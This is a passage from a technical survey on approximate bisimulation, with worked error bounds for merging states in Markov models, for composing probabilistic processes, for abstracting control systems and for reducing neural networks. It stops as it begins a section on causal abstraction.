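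The new factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because the merged model can make an error at every step, and the discounted errors add up to at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest of them.

With the natural weights, the bound is 2ε/(1 − γ)². For γ = 0.9, this is 200ε, while the values range from 0 to 10, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.05. For γ = 0.99, the bound is 20,000ε and the values range from 0 to 100, so ε must be below 0.005. Ferns and colleagues also prove a tighter bound that replaces 2ε with the average distances inside the clusters.

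They tried both bounds on a grid of 25 cells in which an agent can move in four directions or stay put. The sharper bound was much tighter than the simple one. It loosened as γ grew, although its curve had much the same shape as the true error's. They also tested a distance that uses total variation between the probabilities of moving into each bisimulation class. It took between a hundredth and a ten-thousandth of the time to compute, but at high γ it was of little use for merging. As ε increased, the clusters went abruptly from single states to one cluster containing the whole grid.

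Two papers from 2026 extend this kind of bound. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, considers an agent that is still learning, so its value estimates are wrong even for the simplified problem. The abstraction may be soft, meaning that an encoder assigns each state to several abstract states with certain probabilities and a decoder maps back. If V̂ is the estimate for the original states, then in every state

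$$|\hat V - V^*| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\big(\text{learning error} + \text{abstraction error}\big).$$

The learning error is the amount by which one more update would change the abstract values. The abstraction error is the largest expected distance between a state and its reconstruction after encoding and decoding. Together, the two errors limit how far a Bellman update can move V̂. The bound follows because a Bellman update shrinks the distance between any two value functions to at most γ times its previous value, so if an update moves V̂ by at most e, then V̂ is within e/(1 − γ) of V\*.

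Rosas derives from this that a learner should start with a coarse abstraction and refine it once the learning error has fallen to the size of the abstraction error. After that, more practice at the same resolution helps little.

The theorem requires the distance to bound the effect of one update for a class of value functions that includes V̂. For a Kantorovich distance, this class consists of the non-expansive functions, and an estimate that is constant on each cluster but jumps between clusters may not belong to it. Rosas's algorithm also minimizes an average distance, because computing the worst-case distance often takes a lot of computation, and an average limits the worst case only under further assumptions.

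Nixon (2026), in *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction*, treats agents that cannot see the state and have only a history of observations. He fixes a family of controllers with limited memory and a horizon of T steps, and merges histories if no controller in the family produces future observations from them that are more than ε apart in Kantorovich distance. The expected reward of any controller in the family then changes by at most

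$$L_R\,T\,\varepsilon,$$

where L_R limits how strongly a difference in observations can affect rewards. If an agent picks the best controller for the merged model and uses it in the original, it loses at most twice this amount, because the merged model may overrate the chosen controller and underrate the best one.

This bound is useful only when L_R is small. In the standard test problem Tiger, an agent listens at two doors and then opens one, gaining 10 if it picks the safe door and losing 100 if it meets the tiger. Because the reward depends on the tiger's hidden position, L_R can be as large as 110, and Nixon calls the bound vacuous. L_R is much smaller for rewards that depend only on what the agent observes.

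### Properties with a deadline

The horizon T plays the same role for Nixon as 1/(1 − γ) does for Ferns and colleagues. Similarly, an ε-bisimulation limits differences in any property that the first k steps decide, such as "an alarm sounds within k steps". Bian and Abate proved in 2017 that the probabilities of such a property from two ε-bisimilar states differ by at most

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^k.$$

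Spork and colleagues state a lemma that shows why. The next steps from two related states can be coupled so that the successors are again related with probability at least 1 − ε. If we run both systems together in this way, all pairs up to step k are related with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵏ. Related states have the same label, so an observer can see different label sequences up to step k only in runs where some pair is not related.

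The bound is exact for some systems. An example, similar to one used by Spork and colleagues, is a pair of production lines with k stations each. One line always passes a part to the next station, while the other loses it with probability ε each time. Stations in the same position are ε-bisimilar, yet the first line completes every part and the second completes only a fraction (1 − ε)ᵏ of them. At ε = 0.01, the difference in completion rates is about 0.10 for 10 steps, 0.63 for 100 and 0.993 for 500. A tolerance of ε is informative for horizons well below 1/ε, but guarantees almost nothing for longer ones in the worst case.

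Spork, Baier and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains*, extended the bound to systems that stay in each state for a random time. Such a state has transition probabilities and also an exit rate, the average number of moves per unit of time while the system is there. They allow an error of ε in the probabilities and a factor of up to $e^\delta$ between the exit rates. If q is the highest exit rate, the probabilities of reaching a goal by time t differ by at most

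$$1 - e^{-qt\,(e^{\delta}(1+\varepsilon)-1)}.$$

When δ = 0, the bound becomes $1-e^{-qt\varepsilon}$, which some chains attain. With one move per minute and ε = 0.01, it reaches 0.63 after 100 minutes, the same as for 100 discrete steps. Solving for ε shows that a tolerance of about 0.00001 is enough to keep the difference below 0.01 over a period with qt = 1,000.

This bound is far too loose when two chains differ only in speed. For example, suppose two machines each finish a job in a single move, one at a rate of 1 per minute and the other at 1.01. The probabilities that they have finished by time t never differ by more than 0.004, and the difference shrinks to zero as t grows. The bound still rises towards 1, because it keeps adding errors after both jobs are done. Spork and colleagues therefore derive an exact formula for chains that differ only by a constant factor in speed, using the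 number of moves needed to reach the goal.

### Eventual outcomes

When there is no deadline for reaching a goal, ε-bisimilar states can have completely different probabilities of reaching it. Take three states, all labeled "waiting". The system never leaves w₁. From w₂ it reaches the goal with probability ε at each step and otherwise stays. From w₀ it moves to w₁ or w₂ with probability 1/2 each. All three are pairwise ε-bisimilar, because in any one step they differ only by the probability ε of reaching the goal. But for any positive ε, the probability of eventually reaching the goal is 1/2 from w₀, 0 from w₁ and 1 from w₂. Spork and colleagues give an example with the same three probabilities, and their 2025 paper gives a continuous-time example with probabilities 2/3, 0 and 1.

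The problem arises because the relation connects states that can reach the goal with a state that cannot. We can fix this by giving exactly the states that cannot reach the goal a separate label, say "hopeless". This adds little computation, since programs that compute reachability probabilities usually find these states first. Now w₁ has a different label from w₀ and w₂. A tolerance below 1/2 no longer relates w₀ to w₂ either, because w₀ leads to a hopeless state with probability 1/2 and w₂ never does.

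With this labelling, a result that Haesaert and coworkers published in 2021 limits the difference for ε-bisimilar states s and t. Let N be the number of steps until a run from s reaches either the goal or a hopeless state. Then

$$|\Pr\nolimits_s(\text{goal}) - \Pr\nolimits_t(\text{goal})| \le \varepsilon\cdot \mathbb{E}_s[N].$$

The coupling from the previous proof explains this bound too. At each step the two runs separate with probability at most ε, and a separation can affect the outcome only if it happens before the outcome is settled. On average there are E[N] steps in which that can happen.

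For the job dispatcher, "done" is the goal and "failed" is hopeless. A running job ends with probability 0.5 each minute, so E[N] is 2. The original server a and the slightly improved server b are 0.001-bisimilar, so their chances of finishing a job differ by at most 0.002. The bisimulation distance between them gives a slightly tighter bound of 0.0014, and the true difference is about 0.0008.

Spork and colleagues show that the bound with E[N] can be exact. Suppose a process waits with probability 0.9 at each step and otherwise succeeds or fails with equal probability, so it takes ten steps on average. A second process succeeds with probability 0.04 per step instead of 0.05, and fails with probability 0.06. The tolerance is 0.01, but the overall chance of success drops from 0.5 to 0.4, a drop of ten times the tolerance.

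All these waiting steps look the same to an observer. Spork and colleagues therefore define weak ε-bisimulation, which compares where a system goes when its label next changes and ignores how long this takes. Its bound is ε times the expected number of label changes. In the example the label changes only once, but the tolerance is 0.1 because it now includes the error accumulated over the waiting steps, so the bound is again 0.1.

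Haesaert and coworkers proved their result for a wider class of properties, those that a finite automaton can recognize from a finite part of the run. This class includes "reach the goal without passing through a danger zone" but not "visit the goal infinitely often", which no finite part of a run can establish.

### Comparing only closed sets

An ε-bisimulation must pass a test for every set of next states. In 2012, D'Innocenzo, Abate and Katoen proposed a more lenient notion that compares probabilities only for sets closed under the relation R, meaning that a set containing a state also contains every state that R relates to it. If R is an equivalence relation, the two notions agree. Otherwise a closed set can be very large, because it must include the states related to its members, the states related to those, and so on.

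Spork and colleagues show the consequences with an example from Bian and Abate, which has a ladder of states u₀, …, uₙ. Each uᵢ leads to outcome x with probability i/n and to outcome y otherwise. If n is at least 1/ε, the relation can connect each state to the next, so every closed set that contains one of them contains the whole ladder. Suppose state s always moves to u₀ and state t always moves to uₙ. Both enter the ladder with probability 1, so they count as close under the lenient notion. But s always ends in y and t always ends in x. The relation depends on the states between u₀ and uₙ, which neither s nor t ever reaches.

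An ε-bisimulation can't include this pair for any ε below 1, since it would have to relate u₀ directly to uₙ. The lenient notion does guarantee that the states it relates satisfy the same "ε-robust" formulas of the logic PCTL, roughly those whose truth value in every state would stay the same if their probability thresholds changed by ε. This guarantee is nearly empty on the ladder, because any threshold for the probability of x lies close to the value at some rung, and that rung prevents the formula from being robust.

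A similar problem affects quasi-lumpability, an older notion for continuous-time chains that limits the difference between transition rates. In an example from the 2025 paper, raising one rate from 10 to 11 changes the chance of one move from 1/2 to 11/21, while lowering another rate cuts the chance of moving to the goal from 1/2 to 1/21. Quasi-lumpability assigns the same tolerance to both changes, although the second alters the system's behavior far more. Spork and colleagues therefore use separate tolerances for probabilities and exit rates. Both tolerances add along a chain of comparisons.

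One can also define closeness directly by the behavior one cares about. Yang, Jansen and Zhang (2017), in *Distribution-based Bisimulation for Labelled Markov Processes*, use the largest difference between the probabilities with which two processes can carry out the same finite sequence of actions. This distance satisfies the triangle inequality, so tolerances add. But errors still accumulate over time. Without a discount, the slightly faulty channel is again at distance 1 from a perfect one.

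### Merging and the loss of additivity

The ladder is also the simplest example of why merging is difficult. Neighboring rungs are 1/n-bisimilar, but u₀ and uₙ behave in opposite ways. This is consistent with additivity because n tolerances of 1/n add up to 1, and a tolerance of 1 allows any difference between states with the same label. But a tool that merged every pair of 1/n-bisimilar states would merge the whole ladder into one state.

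Requiring the relation to be transitive prevents this, because all states in a group are then within ε of each other. Spork and colleagues call such a relation a transitive ε-bisimulation. Each group becomes one state of the merged model, and every original state is ε-bisimilar to the state that replaces it. The bounds for deadlines and for eventual outcomes therefore apply to the merged model.

However, there may be several ways to form the groups. If s is within ε of t, and t is within ε of u, but s and u are too far apart, a tool can merge t with either s or u. Neither choice is better in general, and there is no largest transitive relation that contains both.

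Requiring the relation to be transitive also breaks additivity. A counterexample by Spork and colleagues works roughly as follows. System A starts by moving to one of two states with equal probability, and each of these succeeds with probability 0.5. System B does the same, but its two states succeed with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. With a tolerance of 0.1, a transitive relation can match each of A's states to one of B's. Merging A's two identical states introduces no error and gives a system A′. To relate A′ to B, the merged state would have to share a group with both of B's states, which differ from each other by 0.2. So A′ and A are exactly bisimilar and A and B are related at tolerance 0.1, but A′ and B are not. Ordinary ε-bisimulation does relate A′ and B at that tolerance, because it can relate the merged state to both of B's states without relating those two to each other.

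Despite this failure, a modeler can still bound the total error when she merges states in two stages. Suppose she merges states of a model with tolerance ε₁, then merges states of the result with tolerance ε₂. Each original state is ε₁-bisimilar to its first replacement, which is ε₂-bisimilar to the second. These are ordinary ε-bisimulations, whose tolerances add, so the final model is within ε₁ + ε₂ of the original. However, she cannot assume that a single transitive relation with tolerance ε₁ + ε₂ would have produced the same result in one step.

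A stricter approach merges states only if small changes to the probabilities would make them exactly bisimilar. It goes back to Kiefer and Tang (2021), who wanted to recover the exact merged version of an unknown chain from a slightly inaccurate copy. Spork and colleagues call the resulting relation an ε-perturbed bisimulation. The absolute changes to each state's transition probabilities may add up to at most ε, so at most ε/2 of the probability can move elsewhere. Each state is then ε/2-bisimilar to its replacement, which is half the error of the transitive version, but the relation may merge fewer states.

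Changes of about size ε are not always enough to make two ε-bisimilar systems exactly bisimilar. For every ε between 0 and 1/4, Spork and colleagues construct two ε-bisimilar chains that no perturbation of size 1/4 can make bisimilar. Even when two chains have the same transition graph, the necessary change can be n times ε, for any n. Kiefer and Tang had already found that merging ε-bisimilar states in a bad order can similarly produce a change larger than ε.

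The freedom to choose groups makes these relations hard to compute. Deciding whether two chains are related by some transitive ε-bisimulation, or by some ε-perturbed bisimulation, is NP-complete. A proposed solution is easy to check, but no known algorithm always finds one in polynomial time. The table also includes branching ε-bisimulation, a transitive relation that ignores steps within a group.

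| Relation | Do tolerances add? | Suitable for merging? | Deciding whether two systems are related |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-bisimulation | Yes | No | Polynomial time |
| Weak ε-bisimulation | Yes | No | Open in the 2024 paper |
| Transitive ε-bisimulation | No | Yes | NP-complete |
| ε-perturbed bisimulation | No | Yes | NP-complete |
| Branching ε-bisimulation | No | Yes | NP-complete |

The problem in the first row can be solved in polynomial time, but the known bound grows with the seventh power of the number of states. In the NP-complete cases, a program can check in polynomial time whether a proposed grouping is valid and then build the merged model. A tool can therefore use any heuristic to find groups and still guarantee the error bound, although it may miss a smaller model.

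### Merging when the probabilities are estimates

The undiscounted distance can jump when the probabilities change slightly, so merging even exactly bisimilar states can go wrong if the probabilities come from measurements. A safer rule is to merge only bisimilar states at which the distance is continuous, which Fatmi and colleagues call robustly bisimilar. Robust bisimilarity is transitive, so it sorts states into groups.

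The robust version of bisimilarity gives a larger model because it merges fewer states. In one example, ordinary bisimilarity puts four states into a single group, but the robust version splits them into two pairs. A perturbation of size ε to the chain raises the distance between the two states in one of these pairs only to ε/2.

Whether this precaution is necessary depends on the property. Suppose every row of estimated probabilities is within total variation distance η of the true row. Two states that are bisimilar in the estimated chain are then 2η-bisimilar in the true one, because each row contributes an error of at most η. With η = 0.0001, the two states' probabilities of satisfying any property decided within 100 steps differ by at most about 0.02, whether or not the states are robustly bisimilar. No such limit holds for eventual outcomes, as the leaking loop showed.

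## What happens to the distance when components are combined

Engineers usually change a system one component at a time, for example by replacing a channel in a network protocol or a controller in a building with one that behaves almost the same. Calculating a distance on the whole system often takes too much computation, so they would like to use the distance between the old and new components to infer how much the whole system changes.

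Desharnais and colleagues proposed a condition for this in 2004. Let f be an operation that builds a system out of n components, for instance by running them in parallel. The operation is non-expansive if, for all components,

$$d\big(f(s_1,\dots,s_n),\, f(t_1,\dots,t_n)\big) \le \sum_{i=1}^n d(s_i,t_i).$$

If a non-expansive operation combines three components, and an engineer replaces each with a part at distance 0.01 from the original, the new system is at distance at most 0.03 from the old one. The distance between the systems is bounded by the sum of the distances between their components. For an operation on a single component, this is the usual condition for a non-expansive map.

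*Compositional Bisimulation Metric Reasoning with Probabilistic Process Calculi* (Gebler, Larsen and Tini, 2016) determines which common operations have this property and what weaker conditions the others satisfy. Its processes perform named actions instead of showing labels. Two processes are at distance 1 if one can immediately perform an action that the other cannot. Otherwise, their distance is the usual bisimulation distance, with or without a discount factor c.

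### Sequence, parallel running and choice

A component performs one action and then finishes, but a faulty version of it gets stuck after the action with probability 0.01. Without a discount, the distance between the two versions is 0.01. A second component has a faulty version that gets stuck with probability 0.02. If the two components run one after the other, the original system always finishes, but the system with both faulty versions finishes with probability 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.9702. The distance between the systems is 0.0298, slightly less than 0.03, the sum of the component distances. The result is the same if the components run in parallel.

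Gebler and colleagues prove that for both operations the undiscounted distance is at most

$$1-(1-d_1)(1-d_2) = d_1 + d_2 - d_1d_2,$$

where d₁ and d₂ are the distances between the two versions of each component. Couplings explain the formula. The best coupling for the first component avoids any visible difference with probability 1 − d₁, and the best one for the second does so with probability 1 − d₂. If we run the two couplings independently, both avoid a difference with probability (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂). The faulty components above attain the bound, so no smaller one holds for all components. Yang and colleagues prove the same bound for parallel composition under their distance, which compares the probabilities of action sequences.

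A system that chooses between two components runs only one of them, so its distance is at most the larger of d₁ and d₂. Gebler and colleagues call operations with this bound non-extensive.

For a particular system, these bounds can be much too high. Suppose the faulty component must perform action a before it can get stuck, but has to move in step with a partner that can only perform action b. The system then cannot move, whether or not the component is faulty, so the distance between the two versions is 0. Gebler and colleagues suggest measuring only the differences that the surrounding system can expose, but they leave this to future work.

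### Repetition, replication and copying

If a system runs the first component n times in a row, the faulty version finishes with probability 0.99ⁿ. For n = 2 the distance is 0.0199, almost twice the distance between the components. Repetition is therefore not non-expansive, but it is Lipschitz continuous, which means that some constant K satisfies

$$d\big(f(s_1,\dots,s_n),\, f(t_1,\dots,t_n)\big) \le K\sum_{i=1}^n d(s_i,t_i)$$

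for all components. For n repetitions, K = n is enough.

If the distance is undiscounted, unlimited repetition has no such constant, because the faulty version eventually gets stuck, just as the leaking loop eventually reaches tails. With a discount, the bound is d/(1 − c + d), which is at most d/(1 − c). With c = 0.9 and a 1 percent chance of getting stuck, one round has distance 0.009 and unlimited repetition has distance 0.083, the same as for the loop.

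Replication starts copies of a component side by side instead of one after another. If it never stops, it also needs a discount. But if each round has probability p of being the last, K = 1/p works without a discount, because the expected number of copies is 1/p.

A process can also duplicate itself while running, as when an operating system forks a process. Gebler and colleagues model this with a copy operator, which runs both branches in parallel whenever a process can take a left or a right branch. Each branch may fork again. Suppose a component branches ten times and then performs a last action that fails with probability 0.001. Without copying, the component follows only one path, so its undiscounted distance from a perfect component is 0.001. With copying, it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 parallel branches, and at least one of them fails with probability 0.64. The ratio between the two distances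 has no upper limit across components, so no constant K works for all of them, with or without a discount.

The copy operator does satisfy a weaker condition when there is a discount. An operation is uniformly continuous if, for every tolerance on the whole system, some positive tolerance on the components is enough, whichever components we use. In the first k steps, copying multiplies the distance by at most 2ᵏ, and all later steps together add at most cᵏ. Hence, for every k,

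$$d\big(\text{copy}(s),\text{copy}(t)\big) \le 2^k\, d(s,t) + c^k.$$

For c = 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.1 on the whole system, the best choice is k = 23, which requires the components to be within about 10⁻⁹ of each other. A better proof could loosen this requirement to 2 × 10⁻⁷ at most, because there are components with 20 branchings for which any larger tolerance fails. Uniform continuity guarantees that a suitable component tolerance exists, but it may be too small to achieve in practice.

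| Operation | Undiscounted distance is at most | Condition without a discount | Condition with a discount c < 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | max(d₁, d₂) | Non-extensive | Non-extensive |
| Sequence, parallel running | d₁ + d₂ − d₁d₂ | Non-expansive | Non-expansive |
| n repetitions | 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ | Lipschitz, K = n | Lipschitz, K = n |
| Unlimited repetition | 1 if d > 0 | Not continuous | Lipschitz, K = 1/(1 − c) |
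| Unlimited replication | 1 if d > 0 | Not continuous | Lipschitz, K = 1/(1 − c²) |
| Copying | 1 if d > 0 | Not uniformly continuous | Uniformly continuous, not Lipschitz |

Most of the undiscounted bounds follow from counting. Gebler and Tini (2014), in *Fixed-point Characterization of Compositionality Properties of Probabilistic Processes Combinators*, count how many copies of each component a system starts as it runs. If it uses m(x) copies of component x, and the two versions of x are at distance e(x) < 1, then the two systems are at distance at most

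$$1-\prod_x \big(1-e(x)\big)^{m(x)}.$$

Three copies of a component with distance 0.01 and one copy of a component with distance 0.02 give a bound of 0.049 on the distance of the combined system. When the number of copies started is random, Gebler and Tini weight each possible count by its probability. They derive the counts from the rules that define an operation, so their method also covers operations that nobody has analyzed by hand. If the count is bounded, the operation is uniformly continuous.

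### A protocol with unreliable channels

Gebler and colleagues apply their bounds to the bounded retransmission protocol, in which a remote control sends a stream of N data items to a television. Each transmission of an item is lost with probability p, and each acknowledgment from the television is lost with probability q. If no acknowledgment arrives, the remote control resends the item, up to a fixed number of times, and then aborts the whole stream.

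They compare this protocol with an ideal version whose channels never lose anything. Losses are visible actions in the model, so the undiscounted distance δ between the lossy and the perfect channel is the probability that an item needs at least one retry, 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). The remote control uses the channel N times in sequence. The television is the same in both versions and contributes nothing. The distance between the two protocols is therefore at most

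$$1-(1-\delta)^N.$$

An engineer can use this bound in either direction. If p and q are both 0.001, then δ is about 0.002, and for 20 items the protocol is within 0.039 of the ideal one. Gebler and colleagues start from a requirement that all 20 items arrive with probability at least 99 percent, with at most one retry per item. They translate this into a distance of at most 0.01052 for the protocol and at most 0.00053 for the channel. The values p = 0.0002 and q = 0.00032 satisfy the channel limit, and with them the channel delivers an item without a retry about 99.95 percent of the time.

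This channel is much better than it needs to be to meet the requirement. The distance counts every retry as a difference, even if the item arrives in the end. According to another formula in the same paper, an item with one permitted retry arrives with probability 1 − δ². Twenty independent items then all arrive with probability (1 − δ²)²⁰, which stays above 99 percent for δ up to 0.022, about 40 times the limit that Gebler and colleagues derive. Guaranteeing one particular property by bounding every visible difference can therefore impose a much stricter limit than necessary.

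### Approximate simulation of continuous systems

Many engineered systems have numerical outputs, such as temperatures or positions, and a modeler wants to know how far the outputs of two systems can drift apart. From 2007 on, Girard and Pappas developed approximate simulation and bisimulation for such systems. Suppose h₁ and h₂ map the states of two systems to their outputs. A relation R is an approximate simulation with tolerance ε if every related pair (x, y) satisfies two conditions:

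- The outputs are close: ‖h₁(x) − h₂(y)‖ ≤ ε.
- For every move of the first system from x to some x′, the second system has a move from y to some y′ such that R relates x′ and y′.

If the second system's moves also have matches in the first, R is an approximate bisimulation. The second condition lets us repeat the argument at every step, so the outputs stay within ε of each other forever.

One way to find such a relation is to look for a simulation function V, which assigns a number to each pair of states. V(x, y) must be at least ‖h₁(x) − h₂(y)‖, and for every transition of the first system, the second must have a transition such that V does not increase. The pairs with V(x, y) ≤ ε then form an approximate simulation with tolerance ε. Checking V involves only single transitions, as does checking that a function d satisfies Δ(d) ≤ d and therefore bounds the bisimulation distance.

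Consider a room that is x degrees warmer than the air outside. Every minute it keeps 90 percent of this difference and gains u degrees from a heater. A modeler who wants finitely many states rounds the temperature to the nearest tenth of a degree after each minute, which adds an error r of at most 0.05:

$$x' = 0.9x + u, \qquad y' = 0.9y + u + r.$$

If the two temperatures are x and y now, the gap between them after one minute is at most 0.9|x − y| + 0.05. A gap of at most 0.5 therefore stays at most 0.5, and a larger gap shrinks. So V(x, y) = max(|x − y|, 0.5) is a simulation function, and two systems that start within 0.5 degrees of each other stay within 0.5 degrees. If a controller then keeps the rounded model below 21.5 degrees, the same heater settings keep the real room below 22.

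The model introduces a new error every minute, but the total stays bounded because the existing error also shrinks by a tenth every minute as the room loses heat. If the room kept all its heat, the error could grow by 0.05 degrees per minute without limit. The leaking Markov chain never leaves the tails state, so its error doesn't shrink in this way.

These tolerances also add across successive abstractions. To prove this, one relates x to z whenever x is related to some intermediate state y and y is related to z.

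*A composition theorem for bisimulation functions* (2013) studies continuous-time systems, where a bisimulation function measures how far two states are from being bisimilar and bounds the distance between the trajectories that start from them. The paper also notes the connection to incremental input-to-state stability, a property from control theory. In a system with this property, two trajectories stay close if they start close and receive similar inputs. In the room, an initial gap shrinks to 0.9ᵏ of its size after k minutes, and a lasting difference of 0.01 degrees per minute in the heater input changes the temperature by at most 0.1 degrees.

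*A general-purpose safe manipulator planning framework for diverse environments without retraining* (2026) applies this kind of argument to planning for robot arms. Part of the method compares a linear system with a model that uses only a fixed number of recent inputs. The two differ because the model approximates the initial state's influence and drops older inputs. Both errors stay bounded however long the system runs. For instance, if each input's effect on the state starts at no more than 1 and halves at every step, dropping all but the ten latest inputs changes the state by less than 0.002.

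### Feedback between components

An error that enters a feedback loop can return to the component where it started. Suppose that each minute two rooms each keep 70 percent of their own temperature and take up 20 percent of their neighbor's, and the modeler again rounds both temperatures, adding an error of at most 0.05. If both gaps are at most v, then a minute later they are at most 0.7v + 0.2v + 0.05, so gaps that start at or below 0.5 stay there. If a badly designed controller raises the neighbor's influence to 40 percent, the next gap can be 1.1v + 0.05, and the gaps can grow without limit, even though an error in either room would still shrink over time if the rooms were separate.

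Control theorists often rule this out with a small-gain condition. The gain of a room is the largest lasting error that it develops per degree of error in its neighbor. In the first case the gain is 0.2/(1 − 0.7) = 2/3, and in the second it is 0.4/(1 − 0.7) = 4/3. For two components, the condition requires the product of the gains to be below 1. The product is 4/9 in the first case and 16/9 in the second. One component may amplify errors as long as the other reduces them enough. A system can fail the condition and still be safe, because the condition doesn't account for whether the errors reinforce or cancel each other.

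In *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Stochastic Interconnected Systems*, Saharsh, Belamfedel Alaoui and colleagues (2026) list several alternatives, including dissipativity, which uses a kind of energy balance for each component, and approximate composition, in which the signal a component receives may differ slightly from the signal its neighbor sends. They extend approximate composition to systems with random noise and prove that local approximate bisimulations carry over to the whole network.

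Most earlier results for noisy networks give a simulation in one direction only. A controller for the abstract model can then be transferred to the real system, but the real system may have a controller even when the model has none. A bisimulation also limits how much the two can differ in this respect.

Saharsh and colleagues first compare the noisy system with a noise-free version, then compare that version with a finite model, so the total error combines the errors from both steps. The first comparison uses a form of incremental stability with an extra constant to account for the noise. It bounds the expected value of the distance, or of a power of the distance, at each time step. This guarantee is weaker than the one for the noise-free room because an average gap of 0.1 degrees allows occasional larger gaps.

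They tested the method on temperature control in a ten-room building and on a ring of 6 to 14 rooms. A standard method that builds one model of all the rooms failed to converge beyond ten rooms. With more than a few rooms, the compositional method was much faster, and the difference grew with each added room.

### Merging neurons

In a feedforward neural network, each neuron multiplies the values of the previous layer by weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Two neurons that always have the same value can be merged. *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (Prabhakar, 2021) gives a condition for merging neurons that resembles probabilistic bisimulation, but uses the weights coming into a neuron instead of the probabilities of the transitions out of a state.

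Prabhakar sorts the neurons of each layer into groups. The members of a group must have the same activation function, the same bias and the same total incoming weight from each group in the previous layer. For example, suppose two merged neurons, both with value v, feed two neurons in the next layer, one with weights 1 and 3 and the other with weights 2 and 2. Both receive 4v, so they can be merged too if their biases and activation functions match. The merged network gives exactly the same outputs as the original. The proof shows that, for each layer, running the layer and then merging its outputs gives the same result as merging its inputs and then running the reduced layer, which is another commuting square.

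A fairly fast algorithm finds the smallest network that exact merging can produce. But few networks contain many neurons that match exactly, so Prabhakar also lets the biases and total weights within a group differ by up to δ. With this tolerance, there may be no single best reduction. In one example with δ = 0.2, a neuron with total weight 1.0 can merge with a neuron of total weight 0.8 or with a third neuron, but the three cannot all merge together.

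To bound the effect on the output, suppose the merged values in one layer are within e of the original ones. In the next layer they are then within

$$e' = ae + b, \qquad a = L\,n\,w, \qquad b = L\,(g\,v+1)\,\delta.$$

L is the Lipschitz constant of the activation function (1 for ReLU), n is the number of neurons in the previous layer and g the number of groups, w is the largest absolute weight, and v is the largest absolute value in the previous layer. The term ae is the old error after it has passed through the weights, and b is the new error from merging. Prabhakar's bound for k layers also doubles the error from layer to layer, because two neurons that are each within e of the same merged value can be 2e apart. The final error is then at most

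$$b\,\frac{(2a)^k-1}{2a-1}.$$

This bound grows exponentially with depth unless 2a is at most 1. For a network with six layers of 50 neurons in 25 groups, weights of at most 0.1, values of at most 1 and δ = 0.001, we get a = 5 and b = 0.026. The bound on the output error is then about 2,900, even though no value exceeds 1. The factor of 2 in 2a seems unnecessary, since the argument for one layer only uses the distance from each neuron to its merged value. Without it, the bound would still be about 100. Much of the remaining looseness comes from a, which is calculated as if every weight were as large as the largest one. Prabhakar illustrates the definitions on networks with a handful of neurons and leaves experiments to future work.

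### Comparing whole networks

Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, avoid this growth by bounding the difference between the two networks' final outputs directly, instead of adding up errors layer by layer. They call two networks approximately bisimilar with precision ε if their outputs differ by at most ε for every input in a given set. To compute ε, they build a merged network that runs both networks on the same input and subtracts their outputs in a final layer. If one network has fewer layers, extra layers pass its values on unchanged. A reachability tool then computes a set that contains every possible output of the merged network, and the largest value in this set bounds the error.

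The calculation uses the weights and activations of both networks together, so errors that cancel inside the networks need not increase the bound. When a network is compressed several times in succession, the precisions of the individual compressions add up, as long as all the comparisons use the same set of inputs.

In the first test, the original was a random network with five hidden layers of 50 neurons and one output. For a small network with two hidden layers of 10 neurons, trained to imitate it, the error bound, which is the most the two networks' outputs can differ, was 26.12.

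The second test used ACAS Xu, a collection of 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with six hidden layers of 50 neurons. Xiang and Shao compressed 27 of them to two hidden layers of 10 neurons and checked one safety property. To account for the compression, they enlarged the set of unsafe outputs by ε. If the small network's outputs all stay outside the enlarged set, the original network is safe; otherwise, the result is uncertain.

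| Original network | Number | Result from the compressed network | Range of ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 18 | Proved safe | 0.0013 to 0.0254 |
| Safe | 6 | Uncertain | 0.0369 to 0.1838 |
| Unsafe | 3 | Uncertain | 0.0018 to 0.0067 |

The method never classified an unsafe network as safe. It proved safety for every safe network with ε up to 0.0254 and for none with a larger ε.

Checking a compressed network took about a second or less, whereas checking an original took up to 504 seconds. But the nine uncertain cases included the slowest originals and took about 1,790 of the roughly 2,240 seconds needed to check all 27 originals. Since these nine still need a full check, the total time falls by only about a fifth. Computing ε also requires a reachability analysis of a merged network that contains the original, so the method is most useful when one value of ε can be used for many safety checks.

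### Networks inside control loops

More recent work gives similar guarantees for networks in a feedback loop, though it doesn't use the term bisimulation. *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation* (2025) shrinks recurrent networks, which carry an internal state between time steps. The reduced network preserves contraction, which means that the effect of differences in its initial state fades over time. It also preserves a limit on how strongly a difference between two input signals can affect the output. In the numerical example this limit was 2, and the estimates for both the original and the reduced networks stayed below it. The output error in simulations was a few percent, even after a large reduction. Contraction limits how each network responds to disturbances, but it does not by itself show that the two networks have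 similar outputs.

*Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025) bounds the output error directly. Model predictive control (MPC) chooses each action by solving an optimization problem, which can be slow, so a neural network learns to imitate the controller. The largest error on the training data bounds the error only at the states in that data. The proof extends the bound to the states in between using the Lipschitz constants of the controller and the network. If both constants are 5 and every state is within 0.01 of a training example, the two controllers can differ by at most 0.1 more than their largest difference on the training data.

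The network then acts on the system like the original controller with a small, bounded disturbance added to its output. Whether the resulting error stays small over time depends on the feedback loop. If a room and its controller together remove a tenth of any temperature error each minute, a control error of 0.05 degrees per minute shifts the temperature by at most 0.5 degrees. If the loop amplifies errors, even an accurate network can drive the system far from its intended behavior.

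## How causal abstraction became approximate, 2017 to 2019

Verification researchers took almost two decades to get from an exact relation to a mature theory of distances, but in causal modeling an approximate definition followed the exact one after two years. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues gave the exact definition in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), where they asked when a coarse model of a system still predicts the effects of interventions correctly.

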